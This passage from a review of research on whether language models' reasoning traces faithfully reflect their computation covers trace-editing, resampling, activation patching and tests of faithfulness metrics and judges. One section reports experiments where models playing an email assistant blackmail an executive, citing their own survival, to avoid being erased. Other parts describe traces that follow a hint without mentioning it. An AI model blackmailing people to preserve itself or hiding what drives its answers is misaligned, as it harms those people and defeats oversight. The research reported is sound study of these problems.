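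The experiment is weaker evidence that the reports were unfaithful. The models had to describe their processing state, which may have changed even though the task did not. Szeider calls stability under such changes necessary but not sufficient for a faithful self-explanation. Stability is clearly not sufficient, since a model that always gave a rating of 4 would pass. But if the sugar-pill interpretation is right, stability is not necessary either, because an accurate report would fail. Deciding between the interpretations would require a measure of the model's internal state that does not depend on the model's own report.

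## Edits that the model would not have written itself

When a false sentence in a reasoning trace does not change the answer, the answer may not depend on that step, or the model may have disregarded the sentence because it did not fit the rest of the trace. Blurred patches raise the same doubt about saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues warn that the function a network has learned may not be well defined for blurred screens, because the agent trained only on screens the game produced.

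Atrey and colleagues avoided this by editing the game state and letting the game render the screen. The model writes the reasoning trace, so the nearest equivalent is to have the model write the replacement text. An edit is on-policy if the model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

### How models react to text they did not write

A model's own text affects it differently from other text, even when the two look alike. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token predictions, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token gets nearly all the probability p. In chat models, entropy was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. The difference was smaller between a model's own answers and other models' answers to the same questions, and it disappeared in models with about 2 billion parameters.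 G. and Lindsey conclude that a model made to continue from someone else's reasoning is in an "unfamiliar state".

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models. The edits ranged from random characters and Wikipedia paragraphs to false steps, and the models still usually reached the right answer. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most kinds of edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers inserted a correct step by another model, one model wrote "Wait", checked the step and then accepted it.

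Two of these edits help to separate the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of an error, because the same outside model wrote both a correct step and an incorrect one. In eight of the nine models, the rest of the trace grew more after the incorrect step. For QwQ-32B, it grew by 8% after the correct step and 16% after the incorrect one, so about half the extra reasoning occurred even when the step was correct. Some of that half may be ordinary variation, since none of the seven conditions left the trace unedited.

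Rewording the trace, by contrast, reduced the models' expressions of doubt. The rewritten text contained fewer phrases such as "let me check", the models continued in the same confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. A drop in accuracy on the paraphrase test may therefore occur because the model checks itself less, rather than because rewording removed a hidden code.

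An edit can change the dependence it is meant to measure. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in stages, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed the first number in the second sum, for example from 511 to 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. Across 256 problems, the model followed the changed number 21.1% of the time.

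They then controlled the model's attention, the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier part of the text. When they forced it to use weights recorded from unedited problems, it followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With weights from other edited problems, it did so 14.7% of the time, so forcing the weights does not by itself explain the increase. The model apparently relies on this number in ordinary use and attends to it less when it looks wrong. A corruption test would have suggested that the step mattered little.

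Fixing a model's attention is itself an unnatural intervention, and most other steps showed the pattern less clearly. But the problem extends beyond small models doing arithmetic. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models sometimes recognise inserted text as not their own, and often return to their usual answer without mentioning this in their output.

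### Handwritten and resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared on-policy and off-policy edits. In its main scenario, a model plays an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. The emails show that an executive is about to erase the assistant and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to reveal the affair. The researchers collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models: two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. They also studied a whistleblowing scenario.

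They tried to discourage these actions by inserting into the trace a sentence that expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, considered consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. They wrote some sentences themselves and took others from other models' traces or from the same model's traces in different contexts. All three kinds count as off-policy. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

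The off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects. In some cases they eliminated the behaviour, but this was not typical.

Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. They recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept to its plan, or changed its plan.

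| Local effect | Resampled | Handwritten | Same model, other context | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 11.4% | 24.5% | 27.6% | 26.1% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 21.1% | 10.7% | 10.3% | 9.7% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 67.4% | 64.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 7.1% | 14.0% | 17.8% | 25.7% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 5.5% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
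| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 87.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 70.5% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan 67.4% of the time, only slightly more often than handwritten ones (64.7%). The models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones, but most of that difference came from cases where they acknowledged the sentence without changing the plan. In the whistleblowing scenario, resampled sentences had a larger advantage in changing the plan.

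These local results differ much less than the effects on the final decision. One reason may be that a plan shift can go in any direction. In one published example, after a handwritten sentence expressing doubt about whether this is really the right approach, the model turns from the executive's passcode to the executive's affair, which brings it closer to blackmail. Another possible reason is that the window covers only a couple of dozen words after the insertion, and the model may return to its old plan later.

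On mathematics problems, the local pattern partly reversed. Models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but 9.2% of the handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%), though resampled sentences had a slightly higher average effect on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a remark about strategy does.

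Typing a sentence into the trace would lead to the same range of continuations as resampling the same sentence in the same place. The methods differ in which sentences they supply. Many off-policy sentences were generic, such as "But I'm not sure." By contrast, one resampled sentence called an idea speculative just after the model had speculated that somebody might have the executive's passcode.

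In a 2026 presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy text triggers error correction, with the model treating it as "not me" or "not relevant". The "not relevant" explanation fits their results better, because sentences that the same model had written in other contexts worked no better than handwritten ones. Whether a sentence fits its context therefore seems to matter more than who wrote it. The researchers also had an AI agent compose sentences using the model's token probabilities, but these too had less effect than resampled ones.

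Another of their experiments shows that text from a different prompt can steer a model when it fits the new prompt. They gave a smaller DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 reasoning traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the opening of each trace to a prompt without the hint. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. This increase was usually gradual, and the model did not immediately depart from the inserted reasoning.

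### Steps that return after removal

Resampling can also measure the effect of removing a step. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by several of the same researchers, explains why forcing an early answer can give the wrong result. If a model always writes a crucial sentence near the end of its trace, every answer forced before that sentence will be poor, so the test can't show which earlier steps led the model towards it. The alternative is to remove one sentence and let the model write everything from there to the answer.

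Macar and colleagues did this 100 times for each sentence. They kept the continuations in which the new sentence differed in meaning from the original, judging this by a numerical measure of similarity, and compared the results with and without the original:

importance = D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the distribution over outcomes after the sentence is replaced, and q is the distribution when it is kept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

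This measure fails if the model restates the removed idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues search the new text for the closest match to the original sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point, and they repeat this until the content no longer reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of times its content reappears. For example, if a plan to threaten the executive returns after the first and second resamplings but not after the third, its resilience is 2.

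They then recalculate importance using only traces in which the content never returns. As an invented example, suppose 80% of continuations end in blackmail when the planning sentence is present. Removing the sentence once lowers the rate to 71%, because most continuations restate the plan. Among continuations that never restate it, the rate is 20%.

| Condition | Blackmail | Other outcome | Importance |
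|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence kept | 80% | 20% | – |
| Removed once | 71% | 29% | 0.02 |
| Content stays absent | 20% | 80% | 0.83 |

The first measure makes the sentence look almost irrelevant, while the stricter one shows a large effect. In the actual blackmail traces, the first measure gave fairly similar values for every type of sentence, but the stricter one gave noticeably higher values for sentences that formed plans.

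However, the stricter measure may exaggerate the importance of plans. A model that has decided against blackmail on other grounds has no reason to write a plan for it. Selecting traces in which the plan stays absent may therefore also select traces in which the model had already made that decision, and the plan's absence would be partly a result of it.

### A stated motive with little measured effect

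In all four models, sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after roughly one to four resamplings. Their importance under the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even though someone reading a trace that ends in blackmail would naturally take them as stating the motive.

If there were only two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.003 would correspond to a change of about four percentage points. Two samples of 100 continuations from that distribution would typically show an importance of about 0.01 by chance. The measured values are therefore no evidence that these sentences had any effect.

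Inserting self-preservation sentences, whether off-policy or resampled, also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Resampled sentences on other themes often had large effects in the same scenario, so the method could evidently detect an influential sentence.

Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are rationalisations and that the decision comes from finding leverage and forming a plan. They call this a null finding and do not claim to settle whether self-preservation influences current models, because their tests do not examine the network's internal activity.

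The prompt provides another possible explanation. It includes the news that the model will soon be erased and an instruction to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Deleting "My primary goal is survival" from the trace leaves both in place, so the threat of erasure could still drive the decision, with the sentence merely restating it. An experimenter could test this by removing the planned erasure from the emails while keeping the affair and some other reason to pressure the executive. The result for the sentences shows only that writing the motive down made little difference, and the motive may still have been present.

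### When unnatural edits are the right test

Jia and Mu accept that their false steps are unnatural, but point out that deployed models increasingly receive text they did not write. A search tool may return a false claim, another AI agent may pass on faulty reasoning, or an attacker may insert misleading text. Off-policy edits are useful for studying these cases because they test how a model handles such text.

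The comparison with tool outputs is imperfect, though. A search result is usually labeled as one, while a corruption test puts a false statement into the model's own reasoning, in the first person. A model might rely on one more than the other. G. and Lindsey did not test contexts that mix a model's own text with tool outputs, and say they do not know how a model's recognition of its own text works there. An experimenter who wants to learn how an agent handles false search results would do better to put the false statement in a search result.

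On-policy edits instead test what a step contributes when the model reasons normally. They take a lot of compute, since a 100-sentence trace requires 10,000 continuations at 100 per sentence. They are also hard to use for testing mistakes that the model rarely makes. If it makes a particular arithmetic error once in 1,000 attempts, an experimenter would need about 1,000 samples to get one example. A handwritten error may therefore be the only practical choice for easy problems.

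Unfamiliar inputs also tend to bias the two kinds of experiment in opposite directions. Atari agents often play badly in unfamiliar states, so an edit can make an agent seem to depend on a feature it does not normally use. Editing a reasoning trace can make a step seem unnecessary when the model normally relies on it, because reasoning models often recover from unfamiliar text. So if a model keeps its answer after a handwritten false step, this is weak evidence that it had been ignoring the original step. A correct step from the same outside source is a useful control, because any difference between the two results is then more likely to come from the error than from the unfamiliar writing.

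## Checking the tests against cases with a known answer

Tests of reasoning traces often disagree. Zaman and Srivastava found that many traces that failed the planted-hint test counted as faithful on other tests, including more than half of them for some models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, trained models to score better on one test and found that their scores on others did not consistently improve. Sun concludes that the tests measure different aspects of faithfulness. But some of the tests may not work, and running them on more traces would not show which.

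Researchers faced the same problem with saliency maps. The randomisation test, which scrambles a network's weights, exposed some faulty methods but did not show what a correct map would look like. Researchers knew what a map should highlight only when they had built in the answer themselves, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their hint pixels.

A check similar to randomisation has exposed a weakness in one test of reasoning traces. The test retrains a model to forget the knowledge behind a step, then checks whether its answer changes. Sun reports that in later experiments by other researchers, making the model forget irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially. A changed answer may come from general damage to the model rather than from losing the knowledge behind that step.

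As *SIFT* (2026) explains, nobody can directly observe whether the computation in a reasoning trace produced the answer, so researchers have to either construct cases where they can infer this or ask experts to judge.

### Same answer, different reasons

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) constructs such cases by editing the facts stored in a model. In its example, one copy of the model is edited to store Berlin as the capital of France, and another to store London. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should answer no. For the Berlin copy, "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is the faithful explanation, and the same sentence with London is unfaithful.

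They then run a faithfulness test on the Berlin copy twice, once with each explanation, and compare the scores. Both explanations are false and would seem equally odd to a reader, so a test that measures only plausibility would fail.

The measure of success is diagnosticity, which Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced for explanations that score the words of an input. It is the probability that a test F ranks two explanations correctly:

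D(F) = P(u ≻ꜰ v | u ≻ v)

Here u ≻ v means that explanation u is more faithful than v, and u ≻ꜰ v means that the test gives u the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava estimate diagnosticity as the share of pairs that the test ranks correctly, counting each tie as half. A test that ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, ties on 10 and gets 20 wrong has a diagnosticity of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss.

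For their unfaithful explanations, Chan and colleagues used random scores. Random words would not work as a written explanation, which is why Zaman and Srivastava turned to editing. They built four tasks:

- In fact-checking, two different false beliefs lead to the same answer, as with Berlin and London.
- In analogy, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to …". It can reach France because both cities are capitals or, if an edit has moved the capital elsewhere, because both are simply cities in those countries.
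- In object counting, the model counts the fruits among a countertop, a grape and a kiwifruit. An edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture, so the answer is still two.
- In multi-hop reasoning, the model needs several facts. Asked whether more people today descend from Genghis Khan than from Julius Caesar, it answers yes whether an edit gives Genghis Khan seven children or eleven, since Caesar had three.

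### How the four text tests did

The tests included the truncation, corruption, paraphrase and filler tests from the 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. Zaman and Srivastava measured how much the answer's probability changed, not only whether the answer changed. A larger change in probability means a more faithful explanation in the truncation, corruption and filler tests, but a less faithful one in the paraphrase test.

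The table gives the diagnosticity for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Corruption | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrase | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
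| Filler | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |

The filler test did best overall and was the only one that beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Truncation did well on some tasks but no better than chance on multi-hop reasoning. Corruption and paraphrase were often close to chance, and a few of their results were clearly below it. With 1,000 counting questions, random guessing would rarely score under 0.47, but the paraphrase test scored 0.385 with Gemma, which means it systematically favoured the wrong explanation.

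The paraphrase test's poor results are unsurprising. The test can catch a code hidden in the wording, but these explanations contain none. Rewording "London is the capital of France" should therefore be no more likely to change the model's answer than rewording the sentence about Berlin.

The corruption test also differed from the original. A small language model swapped one word of the explanation for its opposite, so that the text no longer made sense. In a one-sentence explanation, the swap might or might not change the crucial fact. Replacing the whole explanation with dots always removes that fact, which may be why the filler test did better.

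The near-chance results are a good reason not to call such scores measures of faithfulness, but they do not show that the tests fail to detect whether a trace influences an answer. The Berlin copy can answer "no" from its edited belief without using either explanation. If it does, a truncation test that finds no effect for either explanation is right about influence but still scores 0.5, because diagnosticity gives credit only for picking out the correct description.

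### Probabilities instead of changed answers

In an invented example, the Berlin copy gives "no" a probability of 0.80 when dots replace the explanation, 0.99 with the explanation about Berlin and 0.90 with the one about London. The filler test scores the explanations at 0.19 and 0.10, correctly ranking the Berlin one higher. A version of the test that checks only whether the answer changes would give both explanations the same verdict, because the answer is "no" in all three cases.

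The measured results follow this pattern. With Qwen on fact-checking, switching from yes-or-no scores to probabilities raised the diagnosticity of the filler test from 0.500 to 0.828 and that of the truncation test from 0.496 to 0.756. The corruption test improved on all four tasks, by 0.04 to 0.10. Only the paraphrase test tended to get worse, with lower diagnosticity on three of the four tasks.

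A yes-or-no test with a diagnosticity near 0.5 can still carry some information. If a test ties on 96 of 100 pairs and ranks the other four correctly, its diagnosticity is only 0.52. Such a test might still detect a difference between two models when averaged over thousands of questions, but it would be nearly useless for judging a single trace.

A score based on probabilities ignores the direction of the change, a fault it shares with the blurring formula for saliency maps. If the explanation about London confuses the Berlin copy and lowers its probability of "no" from 0.80 to 0.55, it scores 0.25, higher than the faithful explanation's 0.19. An effect like this could produce results below chance.

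The scores also depended on exactly how the researchers damaged the text. They first replaced every character of an explanation with three dots. Replacing the whole explanation with a single set of three dots improved the filler test on every task except object counting, where it made little difference. When they made truncated explanations end at a grammatically sensible point, the two models' results moved closer together on three tasks and further apart on analogy.

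### Explanations written to order and facts placed in the prompt

In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava generated explanations to match each edit instead of having the models write them, so they knew which explanation belonged to which copy. However, this meant testing a model on text that it might never have written.

They also tried letting the edited copies of Qwen write their own explanations. Diagnosticity was generally lower, though not significantly. On analogy and object counting, these explanations often failed to reflect the edit, so an experimenter could no longer know which explanation was faithful. The explanations were also short. A trace of hundreds of steps could mix faithful and unfaithful parts, which a single label would not capture.

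A more serious limit is that the main experiments changed the prompt rather than the network. The researchers put the new fact at the start of the prompt and told the model to use it, a method known as in-context editing. The faithful explanation then repeats a statement in the prompt, while the unfaithful one contradicts it. A test could therefore rank them correctly just by picking up on which explanation matches the prompt, without detecting anything about how the model reached its answer.

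To check whether the edits had worked, Zaman and Srivastava compared how well each copy predicted the two explanations, expecting it to predict the faithful one better. This was true for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogy pairs, probably because the edits conflicted with well-known facts about capitals. The labels behind Gemma's high analogy scores may therefore often be wrong. The check is also rather lenient, since a model predicts a sentence better when the prompt contains the same fact, whether or not the model uses that fact to answer.

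The analogy task has another weakness. One explanation in each pair is about capitals and the other is about cities, so a test that reacts to this difference in wording could score very high or very low without detecting faithfulness. A test that compares how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation scored 0.318 on this task with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma. One would expect a difference this large if wording strongly affected the scores.

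The researchers also tried MEMIT, which edits facts in the network's weights. It worked better than in-context editing on analogy and object counting but much worse on fact-checking. Apart from fact-checking, diagnosticity did not differ significantly between the two methods. This is some evidence that the results do not depend on having the fact in the prompt, but MEMIT could not handle the multi-hop edits, and the researchers used it only with Qwen.

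### Labels from task design and from people

In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) got known answers by designing tasks where the output shows which intermediate computations must have produced it. They labelled 3,066 traces from 10 models on 13 tasks. Most tests performed close to chance, and they did worse on longer traces.

Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful trace scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. It resembles diagnosticity, but the two traces can come from different questions, so a test also has to give comparable scores to easy and hard problems. The best test for whole traces reached 0.70, and a different test was best for single steps, at 0.59. Neither did well in both settings, and both needed a lot of computation. Sun considers such work important validation but notes that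 its labels remain tied to particular tasks.

People can label traces from a wider range of tasks. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of human-labeled traces for detecting individual unfaithful ones. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used it in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* to check a test that removes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. The test's AUROC was 0.349, so it usually scored unfaithful traces higher than faithful ones.

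Among traces with a correct answer, the average score was 0.230 for those that annotators judged faithful and 0.405 for those they judged post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalisation fails without it. If so, the test measures how strongly the answer depends on the text.

But the annotators could not see how the model reached its answers either. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg had advised against using human judgement in tests of faithfulness. The labels also follow correctness closely, with 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful ending in a wrong answer. Calling every wrong answer unfaithful gave an AUROC of 0.696, at least as good as any automatic measure. A language model acting as judge reached 0.782, but it read the same text as the annotators and may have applied similar standards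 of good reasoning.

Angdembay and colleagues therefore repeated the check without human labels. They took problems a model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the traces in which it switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. The step-removal test again did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison traces came from problems the models had solved unaided, where removing a step should matter less anyway. The hint was also not always necessary, since one fresh attempt without it solved 59% of the supposedly hint-dependent problems.

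### Predicting the new answer in advance

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model used a particular step, because almost any disturbance can change an answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, September 2026) uses a stricter criterion, under which an intervention counts only if the model switches to the specific answer that the altered step implies. Xiong and colleagues had applied a similar idea to shifted answer letters, but only in tests that edited the text.

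Each task is a chain of lookups among made-up names. Suppose the prompt states that the mentor of Dax is Pell, the rival of Pell is Sorn and the rival of Tib is Wug. When asked for the rival of Dax's mentor, the model writes "Pell" as its first step and answers "Sorn". If the experimenter replaces Pell with Tib in that step, a model that uses the step should answer "Wug". If the model still answers "Sorn", the step made no difference. An answer other than "Wug" or "Sorn" counts as a disruption.

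Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane made this replacement in two ways. In the first, they edited the text, deleted the rest of the trace, and let the model continue. In the second, they used internal patching, which copies a network's activity at one point in one run into a chosen point in another run, leaving the written text unchanged. If the answer then changes to the one the copied activity implies, that activity carried information the model used.

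They wrote 50 problems for each chain length from two to six lookups. Qwen3-4B solved 224 of the 250 in the required format, and the researchers used only those runs. At layer 8 of the network's 36 layers, patching gave these results:

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Text of the step edited | 88.2% |
| Fact in the prompt patched | 83% |
| Step patched | 76.9% |
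| Same activity patched at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activity patched after the answer | 0% |

Patching at random positions shows how often the copied activity produces the predicted answer when it is in the wrong place, a rate that someone might otherwise assume is zero. Patching the fact in the prompt gives a practical ceiling by showing how well the method works when the model has to use the information. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also copied in a name from an unrelated problem, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases. Up to 19% of the patches to steps changed the answer to one that wasn't predicted, and a test that counted every changed answer would have included them.

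Patching the steps reaches 76.9%, which is about 93% of the 83% ceiling, slightly less than the 96% in the paper. So these written steps mostly did affect the answer in the way their content implies.

On the same cases, text editing scored 11.4 percentage points higher than patching. In 111 cases only the text edit produced the predicted answer, and in 14 only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, perhaps because the model reads the altered text and follows it. They recommend treating scores from text edits as upper bounds.

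The gap could also mean that patching misses some reliance. Even when the researchers patched the fact that the model needed, patching failed in 17% of cases, and text editing scored higher than the resulting 83%, which was supposed to be a ceiling. After a patch at layer 8, the network's earlier layers can still process the original name in the text. The researchers also had to cut part of the patch when the original and replacement names had different lengths. It would be safer to treat 76.9% as a low estimate and 88.2% as a high one.

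The gap was widest on the shortest chains. It was 20.2 points for two lookups and 6.6 for six. This fits the idea that a model can solve a short chain internally but will still follow an altered step when given one.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B switched to the predicted answer 54.8% of the time after patching and 67.6% after text edits. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on chains of two lookups to 29.7% on chains of six, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret this as the weaker model's steps becoming decorative as problems get harder. But the smaller model must also complete the altered chain without a mistake to reach the predicted answer. It solved only 120 of the 250 original problems in the required format, so some failures may be ordinary errors. Text edits also worked less well on the longest chains, producing the predicted answer at most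 about 49% of the time.

Both models are small and from the same family, and looking up made-up names is far simpler than most reasoning. The design also relies on knowing exactly what each step should lead to. An experimenter could rarely work out a single new answer from a changed step in a trace about a legal question or a plan.

Other internal tests have good controls but no known answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated a network's activity into thousands of features and identified those active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after a trace. Removing these shared features made the direct answer much less probable, while removing randomly chosen ones had almost no effect. The researchers take a large drop in probability as a sign of a more faithful trace. But they included only questions on which the model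 gave the same answer both times, so some of the shared features may just represent that answer. An irrelevant trace ending in the same answer might also score well, so testing one would be a useful control.

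## Whether readers can tell which reasoning steps matter

Patching a network or sampling dozens of continuations for every reasoning trace takes too much computation, so a person or, often, another language model acting as a judge usually just reads the text. Developers use such judges to find errors in traces, rate their faithfulness and score individual steps during training. These uses assume that a reader can tell from the text what each step did.

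### What counts as an important step

Du and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring a step's advantage, or how much it changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In the geometry solution with two similar-looking self-checks, one check had an advantage of about 0. The other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of one point, had an advantage of about 0.42.

Each estimate comes from 50 continuations, which is too few to measure a single step well. If the true chance is 50% before and after a step, two samples of 50 will differ by 10 percentage points or more about a third of the time. Du and colleagues therefore pooled neighbouring steps and looked for places where the estimates shifted from one steady level to another. They called a step consequential if it marked such a shift and the change was at least 95% likely to exceed 10 points. When they repeated the selection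 on half of the continuations, 97% to 99% of the steps they found also qualified on the other half. When they compared steps one at a time, only 10% to 36% did.

Only about 2% of the steps in the main test were consequential, and about 0.5% were when the model wrote long traces in thinking mode.

A needed step can have little advantage if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. Du and colleagues prove that the effect of a step compared with its alternatives is A/(1 − π), where A is the advantage and π is the chance that the model writes that step next. Suppose a model writes a key step 90% of the time, and reaches its answer 90% of the time after that step but 10% of the time after any other. Before the step, its chance of reaching the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the step's advantage is only 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08, too small to count as consequential. Compared with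 the alternatives, the step raises the chance by 0.08/0.1 = 0.80. A reader could therefore reasonably call the step crucial and still be marked wrong by a test based on advantage.

### How well judges and critics found the important steps

The main test used maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off. Four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters acted as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and one step, and estimated the step's advantage. Du and colleagues also trained critics by fine-tuning the same four models on measured values from other solutions.

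They scored both by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the reader flags. Flagging steps at random gives an area of about 0.02. A perfect reader would not reach 1, because the labels contain sampling noise. The researchers estimated a realistic ceiling of about 0.6 by using one half of the continuations to predict labels derived from the other half.

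The best judge, a 27-billion-parameter model, reached 0.065 on one set of problems and 0.080 on another. The critics did better, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The ranges below cover all four critics and both sets of problems.

| Critics' results | Critics | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Area, incorrect solutions | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
| Area, correct solutions | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |
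| Precision of top 0.5% of picks, incorrect solutions | 0.55–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Precision of top 0.5% of picks, correct solutions | 0.08–0.29 | 0.56–0.72 |

In incorrect solutions, the critics' most confident picks were about as accurate as they could be given the noise. Some of these picks may have been easy, since the consequential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, which a critic can recognise by its form. In correct solutions, a consequential step would show where the model worked out the problem, but most of the critics' picks were wrong.

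Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. The critics' results support this, because larger critics were hardly better than small ones. The untrained judges provide weaker support, because they improved with size and none had more than 32 billion parameters, so a frontier model might do considerably better. The judges' results also depended on what they were asked. When they instead estimated the probability of reaching the answer before and after each step, the difference between the two estimates was no better than random guessing at identifying the steps that mattered, whatever the judge's size.

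### Answers that were likely from the start

Du and colleagues also tracked the chance of reaching the correct answer throughout the solution. For Qwen3-1.7B, this chance stayed above 50% from the first step onwards in 24% of responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. With thinking mode off, this share rose from 25% for the smallest model to 39% for the largest, which had 8 billion parameters. The researchers conclude that thinking mode and model size help mostly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins".

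That claim goes further than the measurement, which gives the chance of success if the model carries on reasoning. Before writing a digit, someone who can do long division already has a high chance of reaching the right answer, but they still need to do the division. To find out whether a model already has the answer, an experimenter has to make it answer immediately, as the truncation test does.

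The model's eventual wrong answer was likely from start to finish in only 1% to 3% of incorrect responses without thinking mode, and in 12.4% with it.

A hint in the prompt can make consequential reasoning steps much less common. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of the traces contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did. In one published example, the model argues both sides for several paragraphs, which a reader would take for deliberation, although its chance of reaching its final verdict is close to 100% throughout.

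### Judges looking for planted errors

A judge that cannot identify the influential steps may still be able to check whether the steps are sound. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this on 450 maths solutions in which people had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step in the middle so that it no longer followed from the earlier ones. The judges either checked that step alone, with the preceding steps as context, or searched the whole solution for an error.

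| Judge | One step: error caught | One step: sound step flagged | Whole solution: error reported | Whole solution: right step named | Whole solution: sound solution flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

A judge that reports an error in nine out of ten flawed solutions is less impressive when it also reports one in about half of the sound solutions. Without the tests on unaltered solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 would also have looked like the best judge of single steps.

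The judges scored solutions with missing steps too highly. Mittal and Arike deleted up to 70% of the steps in the middle of each solution and asked the judges to score its completeness from 0 to 4. At 70%, the judges' average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave an average of 2.2 when shown which steps were missing. The benchmark uses GPT-4.1's scores as its reference, and no human checked them.

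In the benchmark, the first property, "causality", means that each step follows logically from the previous ones, so a judge could score perfectly without knowing which steps influenced the answer. All three judges date from 2025, and each task used a single prompt. Prompts can matter a great deal. In Jia and Mu's study, the share of silent bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four sets of instructions.

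### What people get wrong

Levy and colleagues, whose participants chose the influential step 29% of the time, counted a step as influential if removing only that step changed the meaning of a particular later sentence. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving school maths problems. Participants had at least a bachelor's degree, could earn bonuses for accuracy, and saw how the later sentence would begin without the influential step. Even so, nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

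People often made the same mistakes. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step, but that step was correct on only 40% of those questions.

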